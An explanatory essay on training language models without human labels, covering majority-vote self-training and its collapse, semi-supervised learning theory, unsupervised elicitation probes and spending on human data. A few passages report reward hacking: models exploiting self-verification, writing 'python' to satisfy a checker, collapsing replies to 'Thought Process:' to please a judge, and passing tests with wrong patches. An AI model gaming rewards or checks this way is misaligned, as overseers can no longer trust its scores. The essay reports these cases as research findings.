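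The formula does not use the correct answer. Three updates raise the model's accuracy on this problem from 40% to 84% if the majority answer is right, but lower it from 25% to 7% if the second answer is right.

He and colleagues' theorem covers what happens if this continues. It makes two assumptions:

- The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update makes real progress, covering at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the best response.

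The probability of the initial majority answer then converges to 1, though the model may still reach that answer by different routes, in the same proportions as before. Convergence is geometric, meaning the total probability of the other answers eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update. That factor is exactly e^(−1/β), or one half in the example, only if every update reaches the best response. Real training takes a single small step per update, so it converges more slowly.

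To check the assumptions, including that the most common answer stays the same during training, the researchers trained a model on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per vote. The most common answer never changed. On one problem, its share of the attempts rose from under 7% to 99% after 50 steps. This assumption is less certain with the eight attempts per vote that they normally used.

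Taking more votes does not help when the model's most common answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues distinguish this error from sampling noise, where a small sample happens to favour an answer the model doesn't usually give. Larger samples remove only the noise. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, then by their bound a majority vote among 201 attempts will be wrong at least 98% of the time, and the result will look reliable.

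Sharpening can still raise accuracy a good deal. If a model's average attempt is right 40% of the time but its majority vote is right on 60% of problems, sharpening it toward the majority answer on every problem raises accuracy to 60%. Accuracy could not rise further unless some majority answers changed. In *TTRL*, however, a small Qwen model's average accuracy on AMC after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. Training on one problem must therefore have changed the majority answers to others.

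He and colleagues observed this directly when they trained the model separately on each of six problems whose most highly rewarded attempt was usually wrong. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. The theorem describes one problem at a time, so it does not cover these effects between problems, which can be helpful or harmful.

### Early gains and later collapse

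He and colleagues then trained the Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with gold labels. On three competition tests, training on votes matched or beat training on gold labels at first. Training on votes then collapsed, meaning that the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They also adjusted four training settings for each of five rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

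A separate experiment trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using an entropy reward instead of votes. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already had.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems after self-rewarded training and learned to solve another 0.7%, although their average accuracy stayed level or rose.

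Models differ in how long they can train before collapsing. A Llama base model collapsed by step 40 and a Qwen2.5 base model by step 200. Across seven models, those that lasted longest also gained most from ordinary training with gold labels. The models best suited to learning from their own votes may therefore also be the ones that benefit most from labels. He and colleagues propose the collapse step as a way to choose a base model with little compute. They describe it as needing no gold labels, but they define it as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, and checking that requires gold labels.

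The number of training problems also affected whether training collapsed. In runs of 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but consistently collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved the model on two other tests even when almost every initial vote on those problems was wrong.

He et al.'s explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, while hundreds of problems force a change in its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. This complicates the argument from scale, because pretraining improves with more unlabelled text, but here more unlabelled problems made training less stable.

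### A race between separate and shared learning

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical account of why more problems make collapse likelier. In the simplest version, every problem has two possible answers, + and −. The model's preference on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here zᵢ is the log-odds of answering + on problem i, uᵢ is specific to that problem, and v is shared by all the problems. In a language model, v could be a tendency to give a particular number or short answers. The coupling λ measures how strongly v affects the answer to each problem.

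Voting trains both parts. It pushes each uᵢ towards the answer the model already favours on that problem, which is the sharpening that He and colleagues described. But with N problems, each one receives only 1/N of the training, so the sharpening slows as N grows. Every problem pushes the shared part, and the rate at which it can grow doesn't depend on N.

If half the problems favour + and half favour −, the pushes on v nearly cancel. Random sampling still leaves a small imbalance. If it is towards +, more of the votes come out as +, and the imbalance keeps growing while the model has no firm answers. With votes among three attempts, once the model gives its preferred answer to a problem more than about 79% of the time, the shared push no longer tends to change that answer. If the separate preferences become firm before the shared part grows large enough, each problem keeps its own answer.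 Otherwise, the model gives the same answer to every problem. A larger N slows the separate learning, which gives the shared part more time to grow.

The critical number of problems, above which collapse is likely, is approximately

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F* / F(a)])

- δ is the size of the initial imbalance.
- λ is the coupling, so doubling it cuts the critical number to about a quarter.
- a is the initial confidence, measured as the log-odds of the preferred answer.
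- F(a) is the average speed at which a problem with confidence a sharpens.
- F* is the highest such speed, which occurs at the 79% boundary.

The critical number is high if the imbalance starts small, the problems share little and the model is already fairly confident. Suppose the model prefers one answer 62% of the time, so that a is 0.5, and λ is 0.1. Then F(a) is 0.058, F* is 0.096 and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.51. The numerator is about 2.6 in Ding's simulations, which gives a critical number just over 500. In the simulations with these settings, the change came at about 536 problems. Some agreement is expected because the 2.6 was fitted to simulations of the same model, but the same constant also worked for critical numbers from 60 to 8,740.

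In this simplified model, a population of problems never collapses, whatever its size, if every problem starts beyond the 79% boundary. This is some reason to expect scale to help, because a larger language model may be confident about more problems and could then train safely on more of them, although these are also the problems on which it has the least left to learn.

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The network received six digits and had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. It trained briefly on labels, then on its own votes. One version had no shared direction, because its design forced it to reverse its answer when the two halves of the input were swapped. That version never collapsed. When Ding restored a shared direction, it collapsed, and nearly every run failed when the coupling was strong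 enough. In the ordinary version, collapse was more common when there were more problems or when the starting model was less confident.

These results support the mechanism, but the numerical predictions were poor. Predictions from the initial network matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. For one confident network, the theory predicted almost no risk, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. One reason is that the couplings can change during training. Ding also tried rewarding the network for keeping the two answers balanced overall. This stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory explains the direction of He and colleagues' result but not why the change came between 128 and 512 problems.

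### Staying small, or buying a few labels

One way to avoid collapse is to use voting only where it is safe, such as on small sets of problems. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy on that test rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved too. *TTRL* also used a small AMC set, with 83 problems. A company could adapt a model to each small batch of questions in this way, but it would have to pay for training on every batch, and the benefit is limited to what the model already tends to get right.

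A second reply is to trust fewer votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and marks some answers as wrong to narrow the search. This should help with weak majorities. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that methods without an outside signal can delay collapse but can't correct a systematically wrong consensus.

A third is to buy labels for the problems where they matter most. A different team, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first confirmed that wrong votes cause the collapse. When they used gold labels to remove the problems with wrong votes, training became stable. Their method, CARE, then tries to find those problems without knowing the answers. At each step, it works as follows:

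1. A small classifier estimates whether the vote on each problem is right, using such clues as the spread of answers and the length of the responses.
2. The model trains on the votes that look most reliable.
3. For the remaining problems, a second classifier predicts how much a true label would change the training signal.
4. The researchers supply true labels where the predicted change is largest, up to 20% of all problems, and the model skips the rest.

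The classifiers learn from the labels as they arrive. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for Qwen3 base models with three different parameter counts.

| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, plus labels for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with labels for a chosen 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
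| Labels for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labeling a random 20% of the problems hardly helped and did not prevent collapse, because the wrong votes on the other 80% remained. Training on those labels alone worked better than mixing them with votes. CARE closed between 56% and 88% of the gap between training on votes and training on full labels. It still used about 3,400 labels for each pass, or 20% of some 17,000 problems. With the smallest model, labels for 40% of the problems were enough to match full supervision.

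The table also shows how the gap between votes and labels changes with model size, since each column compares the two on the same model. Training with labels for every problem beat training with votes by 3.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 9.1 at 4 billion and 8.1 at 8 billion. Voting improved with size, as premise 2 of the argument from scale requires, but the gap was wider at 8 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion. This is one of the few direct tests of whether the gap closes, though the range of sizes is narrow and the smallest model may have been too weak to benefit much from either kind of training.

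### Verifiers in place of labels

Code and formal mathematics allow a different solution, because a computer can check the work. Checking is often much easier than solving, as He and colleagues observe. Finding the integral of a function can be hard, for instance, but a program can test a proposed answer by evaluating it at a few points.

Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, creates its own programming problems, obtains reference solutions by running code, and rewards the model according to tests, so nobody has to write problems or solutions. AlphaProof does something similar for mathematics. It trained on millions of problems that a computer had translated into a formal language. The proof checker Lean tested each proof, which takes seconds even for a proof that a person might need years to find.

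A verifier can also improve voting. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that requires a Lean proof of the majority answer. One model averaged 35.40 across nine tests with this method and 35.56 with true answers. Another method uses a tool to check the attempts and weights the votes by the results. Only 25% to 39% of the attempts the tool approved were right, but the method still beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons.

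He and colleagues tried a weaker version in which the model is its own verifier. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote solutions and then judged whether each one was correct. About 200 steps into training, it began to exploit its own judgements and the accuracy of the rewards fell, but the accuracy recovered and the model kept improving. The model trained on 4,000 problems, far more than voting could handle safely. Post-training on other tasks made the method more dependable. The base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the instruction to check its work, whereas the post-trained model succeeded with both.

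The researchers argue that an external verifier stays reliable as the model improves because its verdicts don't depend on the model. This is true of how the verifier applies its rules, but the rules may not capture what the developer wanted. Lean, for example, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Software tests are an even looser check. For 28.5% of the tasks that one audit sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, a deliberate attack found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong.

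How much such errors matter depends mostly on whether the model can learn to cause them. When researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of problems, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But in another experiment, the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to write the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. This distinction helps explain why voting fails. A model can always produce its own most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, the model can still earn the reward by giving it.

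### Whether a verifier is supervision

Verifiers differ in how much people have to supply.

| Source of the reward | What it tests | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer | An answer to every problem |
| Hand-written tests | A program's results on chosen inputs | Expected results for every problem |
| Running a program | What the program does | A programming language |
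| Proof checker | Whether a proof establishes a statement | The rules of logic, and often the original problems |
| Majority vote | Agreement among attempts | Only the problems |

Only the first two rows involve labels. People also had to build the tools that run programs and check proofs, but only once, and each tool can then test any number of attempts without further human work. A base model that learns only from such a tool therefore still counts as strictly unsupervised.

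This is also the most plausible way for a method without labels to overtake a supervised one in practice. People can write only so many solutions, and they make mistakes, while a proof checker can evaluate proofs that no person has thought of. However, such a win would be only indirect evidence for the argument from scale, because much of it would be due to the verifier. A developer can also use a verifier and labels together.

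Most tasks have no such verifier. In medicine, science and open-ended writing, developers use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, and language models that act as judges. Both reintroduce human standards. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical test, compared with 35.9 for models trained with rubrics written with them. Judges are also easy to exploit. One judge gave high scores to a standard opening, and 94% of the responses from the model it was training became the words "Thought Process:".

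The shop is in the same position, because no program can verify whether a customer's message is a complaint. The shop could still have its sorter label each message several times and train it on the most common label. If the sorter labels a refund request a query in six attempts out of ten, training will push it towards always doing so, even if the clerk files refund requests as complaints.

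## Tasks that unlabelled text does not define

The clerk's habit of filing refund requests as complaints is specific to one shop. If nobody has written it down, no model can learn it from text, however large. Labels for such a task define the right answer as well as helping a model produce it. This is the main objection in principle to the argument from scale, which assumes that labels mostly bring out what a large model already knows.

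### Groups without names

Suppose the clerk writes only "1" or "2" on each message and never explains the numbers. Unlabelled messages may still reveal two groups. If η is the share of messages in category 1, and f₁ and f₂ give the probability of each possible message x within the two categories, the overall probability of x is

p(x) = η · f₁(x) + (1 − η) · f₂(x)

Swapping the names "1" and "2" only changes the order of the terms. Both namings fit the messages equally well, so no number of messages can determine which is right. CCS has the same symmetry, so its developers used gold labels to decide which of its two groups meant "Yes".

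Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the Exponential Value of Labeled Samples*, worked out how much labels help in this situation. They assumed that f₁ and f₂ come from a known family of distributions and are identifiable, meaning that p(x) determines both of them except for their names. With unlimited unlabelled examples, a learner can then find the best boundary between the groups. If the groups overlap, even this boundary misclassifies a share R* of the examples, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve.

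With no labels, the learner has to guess the names, so its expected error is 1/2. With one label, it names the groups to agree with that label, and the error becomes

2R*(1 − R*)

If R* is 5%, the labelled example lies on the expected side of the boundary 95% of the time. The learner then gets the class names right and misclassifies 5% of new examples. The other 5% of the time it swaps the names and misclassifies 95%, so its average error is 9.5%. The excess over 5% shrinks exponentially with further labels. Even a majority vote among three labels lowers the error to 5.7%, and five labels lower it to 5.1%.

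Under these assumptions, a learner gets nearly all the information it needs from unlabelled data, but with no labels at all it does no better than chance. A believer in scale could fairly call the need for five labels negligible. The assumptions are strong, though, since they require each category to match one of the groups in the data. In *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, Sinha and Belkin (2007) studied what happens when the assumed family of distributions is only roughly right. The first labels still reduce the error quickly, but only until the excess error is about as large as the mismatch between the assumed and real distributions. After that, the learner has to find the boundary itself from labels, and halving the excess error takes about four times as many. Beyond a certain number, more unlabelled examples don't help, because they only give a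 more precise estimate of a model that is slightly wrong.

### How little the shape of the data may reveal

Unlabelled data help much less if nothing connects the categories to the groups in the data. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) asked how many labels a learner would save if it knew p(x) perfectly, which is more than any finite set of examples could provide.

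They studied simple tasks on a line. Imagine that the shop ranks its messages by how angry they sound and calls everything above some unknown point a complaint. A learner that ignores the unlabelled messages needs at most

ln(1/δ) / ε

labels, where ε is the error it can tolerate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For an error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to 300 labels. A learner that knows p(x) can place its cut between the calmest known complaint and the angriest known query, so that half of the messages in between fall on each side. It then needs at most 185 labels. The saving approaches a factor of two as δ shrinks, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that no method can do appreciably better.

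Their proof stretches and squeezes the line, which can spread any smooth distribution evenly without changing the order of the messages. All smooth distributions therefore pose the same problem, and their bumps and gaps carry no information about where the cut belongs. They conjectured that something similar holds for other kinds of task, but proved it only for cuts and intervals on a line.

A common way to use unlabelled data is to assume that the boundary between categories lies where examples are sparse. This assumption can be wrong even when each category forms a single group. In one case from Ben-David and colleagues, where the categories are two overlapping bell curves, the best boundary misclassifies about 17% of examples, while a boundary at the sparsest point misclassifies 21%. In another, placing the boundary at the sparsest point doubles the error.

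Later theory is more favourable to unlabelled data. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, reached the opposite conclusion for specially constructed tasks. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, objected that earlier such constructions let the set of tasks change with the number of examples. But they also found fixed sets of tasks on which unlabelled data make a large difference. In one, the excess error falls in proportion to 1/ℓ instead of 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of labels, so reducing the error to a tenth takes ten times as many labels rather than a hundred times as many. These gains still require tasks in which the distribution of the examples carries information about their labels.

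### What knowledge of language adds

The classical theory treats category names as arbitrary symbols. But the shop's clerk writes "complaint", and a pretrained model has learned from text how people use that word. This knowledge supplies the missing connection between the messages and their labels. It settles which group is which, as the word "harmless" did in Wen and colleagues' four statements, and roughly where the boundary lies. The theory still holds, but it now requires the more plausible assumption that whoever set the task uses words as other people do.

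*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains why a few words can be enough. A few examples or a short description will usually teach someone what an avocado is, because the teacher and the learner already have similar experience and have divided it up in similar ways. Pretraining gives a model a version of that shared experience.

Unlabelled text can also lead the model to the wrong concept. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues designed a task around an imagined person who particularly likes poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, then filtered them so that only one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". That poem was defined as the better one. ICM received only the poems and an instruction to judge which was better. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it did no better than random guessing.

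The model almost certainly recognised the word "sun", so it could have applied the rule. But it had no basis for choosing that rule over any other, and a larger model with better literary judgement would have none either. Wen and colleagues deliberately made the task impossible. Few real categories depart so far from ordinary meaning, though some, like the shop's complaints, depart from it slightly.

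### When another feature stands out more

An unsupervised method may also miss a concept that the model does have, because another concept fits the method's criterion just as well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this for CCS in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can assign probability 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the property holds, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both parts of the CCS loss are zero, and the loss doesn't favour a probe that tracks truth over this one.

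The theorem shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them. To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Three unsupervised methods had been good at separating favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, but now scored 50%, the same as guessing. Two of them sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes.

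In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues expect this difficulty to persist in more sophisticated methods, because a model that can represent what is true can also represent what a character believes.

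### Three conditions that benchmarks leave out

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on base Llama models, under three conditions that are common in practice but rare in benchmarks. Their unsupervised methods included zero-shot prompting, bootstrapping, CCS and a probe based on PCA, which finds the direction in which data vary most. They also tried easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on labels from an easy task (here, whether one number is larger than another) and then applies it to the harder one. This method needs no labels for the harder task, but it is not strictly unsupervised.

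#### Misleading features

The researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter model pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong. When they added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they instead added extra punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its tense, within 2. The researchers suggest that a professor's approval is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

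Professors are usually right about school arithmetic, so trusting one is sensible unless the prompt says otherwise. The results on political statements are harder to justify. Each statement came from a fact-checking website and had two unrelated labels, one for accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, all but one type of method still matched leaning better than accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The small model may have lacked many of the political facts, which would make leaning easier to detect than accuracy, but recognising a sexually explicit comment requires no such knowledge.

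#### Unbalanced training sets

A shop may receive fifty queries for every complaint, and without labels nobody knows the ratio in advance. To test how such imbalance affects performance, researchers varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution was correct than when half were.

This was expected, because both methods subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version. If every solution is correct, every "Yes" version is true, so the subtraction should remove information about truth along with the effect of the word. The same reasoning applies when every solution is wrong, but then the two methods did at least as well as with a balanced set. The researchers called this surprising and did not explain it. An imbalance does not always hurt, but a user without labels can't tell which case applies.

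#### Questions with no right answer

For the last condition, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores and opinions something in between. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½ · variance of the scores on mathematics / variance of an equal mixture of all the scores

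Relative confidence is close to 100% if the opinions all receive about the same middling score, and 50% if their scores are distributed exactly like the mathematics scores. With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods separated right solutions from wrong ones well, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a March 2026 post by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, reports that bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Other methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics. The researchers acknowledge that this mixture of subjects is artificial, and it may have made that mistake more likely.

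#### Combining methods

The researchers also tested combinations, which they hoped would do better. One trained a probe on both the CCS loss and labels from the easy task. Others combined up to 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the rest or by its performance on the easy task. Combining PCA probes was the only approach that resisted interference from political leaning when the prompt asked about accuracy, but it did not resist interference from toxicity in the online comments. No single or combined method did well under all three conditions.

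These tests leave out ICM and any method that fine-tunes the model, so they don't prove that unsupervised elicitation must fail. But they make the unsupervised probes look better than they are, because the researchers used gold labels to choose the network layer and to decide which direction meant "true". The researchers could also see each failure because they had the answers, whereas the same failure could go unnoticed on a task that people cannot check.

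### Where the standard for a task comes from

Tasks differ in what someone has to provide before there is a right answer at all.

| Source of the standard | Real example | What people provide |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in ordinary language | Whether a film review is favourable | The sentence |
| A long codebook | Which policy position a sentence in a party manifesto expresses | The codebook, and often training in how to use it |
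| Many people's judgements | Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless | The judgements |
| Private or future facts | Whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | The fact, once somebody knows it and reveals it |

The sun poems belong in the first row, although the sentence that defines them was missing from the prompt. Unsupervised methods have come closest to supervised ones on this kind of task.

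A codebook defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of coding political events, notes that writing a codebook takes expertise and repeated revision, and that applying it consistently takes training. Language models are an attractive alternative to trained coders, but they don't always follow the rules. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) gives an example in which the open model Mistral had to classify a sentence from a party manifesto, using a prompt that contained the codebook and several labelled sentences. The correct category was market regulation, which the sixth example illustrated, but Mistral chose economic growth, the category of the example most similar to the sentence.

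The codebook may also be incomplete. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses a codebook for credit claiming, in which politicians present themselves as responsible for some benefit. Agreement among independent coders using the published version was only about 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The original coders could rely on training and discussion, but a newcomer or a model has only the document. When a model's label differs from the gold label, the model may have broken a clear rule, the codebook may have no rule for the case, or the gold label may be wrong.

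For judgements of helpfulness, there isn't even a document to complete. The gold labels in Wen and colleagues' test came from a vote, and four other annotators might have voted differently. A model may still predict such labels without being trained on any. ICM may have beaten single annotators' labels on this task because a model trained on text by many writers predicts the average judgement better than one person does. A model trained on little text by the group whose judgements it has to predict lacks this advantage.

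Private facts can be predictable too, as the bloggers' gender was. ICM and training on gold labels both reached only about 80% accuracy on that task, which may be close to the limit of what can be predicted from the posts. For a future fact, such as who will win the next US presidential election, no label exists yet, so a supervised method has to learn from past elections, which the unlabelled text also describes. Facts that nobody can infer from the input limit both kinds of method, so they alone are no reason to expect supervised methods to do better.

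### Whether a written instruction is enough

In the sun-poem experiment, telling the model to prefer the poem that mentions the sun would almost certainly have solved the problem. It would also have taken far less work than collecting labels, because one sentence can state the whole rule, while each choice between two poems provides at most one bit of information.

But such an instruction is still a form of human supervision, even though it is not a label, so a method that succeeds with it has not learned the task from unlabelled text alone. The human contribution becomes substantial when the instructions grow into a codebook. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers needed codebooks for published political science studies, most of which had not released their own. They read each article in full and had GPT-5.5 draft a codebook from it, but people still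 set the standard for the drafts. The researchers checked every part against the article and revised whatever was inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent with what the original researchers had meant.

Someone must also check how the model interprets the instruction. Canavan and colleagues asked plainly for factual correctness in their prompts, but most methods returned political leaning instead. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to train an assistant to follow a constitution, which is a written set of principles. The model would label which of two replies follows each principle better. They add that people would still need to verify that the model interprets the constitution as its writers intended.

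The simplest check is to read some of the model's labels and mark the mistakes, which amounts to labelling those examples. If the shop's clerk checks 50 messages at random and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. If the clerk finds mistakes and rewrites the instruction, those 50 labels count towards the method's total under Perez and colleagues' rule. That is still few labels, and an instruction with a few dozen checks may be a better trade-off than either thousands of labels or none.

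### Which obstacles scale could remove

Pretraining has already solved the naming problem for categories with ordinary names. Larger models should also follow long codebooks better, since errors like Mistral's come from failing to apply a rule in the prompt. They may also predict a group's opinions better, provided the group has written enough about them.

It is less clear whether scale makes the right concept more salient. Canavan and colleagues tested misleading features only on the 8-billion-parameter model. In a separate test, methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The probe trained on comparing numbers ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 67% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model and 87% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter one. That is a large improvement, but the probe had labels for the easy task of comparing numbers.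 But "Banana" and "Shed" still dominated Chinchilla's activations at 70 billion parameters, and Llama was no less confident about political opinions at that size. Post-training may help more. Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to mislead an instruction-tuned model as clearly as the others, although instruction tuning uses human labels.

The effect of an unbalanced training set depends more on the method than on the model. Canavan and colleagues suggest using a model's rough zero-shot labels to build a more balanced set. Larger models should produce more accurate labels, but the remedy fails if the labels are based on a misleading feature.

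A larger model still cannot learn a standard that nobody has written down or that people have yet to decide. If 6% of the shop's messages are refund requests and the sorter wrongly files all of them as queries, its error rate will be at least 6% however large the model becomes. This raises the error floor in the scaling formula for the method without labels. One sentence from the clerk explaining how to file refund requests would remove this added error, as would a few labelled examples.

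## What developers still use human labels for

The available figures suggest that the companies with the largest models are spending more on human data, although they increasingly pay people to write tests and standards instead of judging individual examples. This spending is some evidence that human labels are not becoming redundant, since a company that could train equally good models without them would save money and time.

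### How much developers spend

There are no good statistics on how much developers spend on human labels. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from late 2025, reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion a year, most of it from about five companies.

The best-documented seller is Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to produce training data and assess models' answers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* drew on its financial documents, and 茄子 (2026) summarised the figures in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models. These customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue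 to contractors, so most of this money buys human work. By June, its annualised revenue was $2 billion, over three times its total for 2025. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that in November Mercor was planning an office in Asia to win more customers there, including Chinese developers.

One seller's growth could come at its rivals' expense, but Scale AI, an older competitor, also expected to grow. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* quotes a Bloomberg report that Scale AI expected sales to rise from about $870 million in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025. Even if it met that target, the two companies together would account for only about a quarter of the $10 billion. The larger estimate is hard to check because the rest would have to come from other sellers.

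OpenAI seems to have reversed its expectations about data spending. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast, probably from 2024, that spending on training data would fall from $500 million a year. Salesforce Ben, a trade news site, reports a more recent forecast that OpenAI's data costs, including human experts and practice environments, will rise to $8 billion by 2030. The two forecasts may not cover the same things, since the first could include licences for existing text. Even so, such a large rise suggests that OpenAI expects to keep needing people's work.

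Compute costs more than human labels. OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and perhaps $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's training costs for 2025 at $4.1 billion. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI later estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

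Researchers disagree about how spending on human data compares with spending on compute. Zhu and Kang argue that human data probably costs more than the compute for training a leading model. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, concluded that spending on compute is much larger than spending on training environments. Both could be right, because environments are only one kind of human data, and a single training run uses only part of a developer's compute.

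### From single replies to whole tasks

For InstructGPT and Llama 2, people mostly wrote or compared replies one at a time. Some of that work continues. In early 2025 the platform Outlier was recruiting journalists as writing experts, according to Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI*. But developers now pay premium prices for smaller datasets made to order by specialists in fields such as programming and finance.

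Labeling has become demanding work, for example in mathematics. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform where mathematicians write problems with answers, and other mathematicians must approve each problem. The advertised rate is $50 an hour, but half of the assigned tasks are reviews of other people's problems, which pay $25. If the model solves a problem quickly, the platform considers it too easy and pays its writer nothing, so the developer pays only for labels on problems that the model can't yet solve easily.

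Other specialists build environments, which are settings in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website. A task adds an instruction, such as "create a table of revenue by region", and an automatic grader that scores the result. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, which it can reuse for later models. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000, and a single task costs $200 to $2,000.

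Anthropic's leaders discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, but Wing VC, an investment firm, estimated the company's spending with coding and computer-use vendors at tens of millions. Only part of this money goes to labels, such as the reference answers inside graders, and some goes to tools, such as simulated websites.

### How a rubric trains a model

A reply to the customer whose parcel arrived crushed has no single correct wording, so it can be graded with a rubric but not with an answer key. Suppose an expert's rubric gives 1 point for an apology, 2 for describing the damage correctly and 3 for offering a remedy that the shop's policy allows. The table shows how this rubric would be used through training, based on practices that Barber and Denain's interviewees described.

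| Step | What happens | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An expert writes the customer's message and the instruction | Which tasks matter |
| 2 | The expert writes the rubric | What a good reply contains, and how much each part counts |
| 3 | The model makes 64 trial attempts | If all fail, a second expert tries the task unaided, to check that it is possible |
| 4 | Reviewers look for high scores that the model got by cheating, and the expert revises the rubric | Whether each high score was deserved |
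| 5 | The model makes a new group of attempts, and a second language model scores each against the rubric | None directly, though the second model has usually learned from human labels |
| 6 | Training makes above-average attempts more likely | None |
| 7 | When about 70% of attempts succeed, the developer replaces the task with a harder one | What to teach next |

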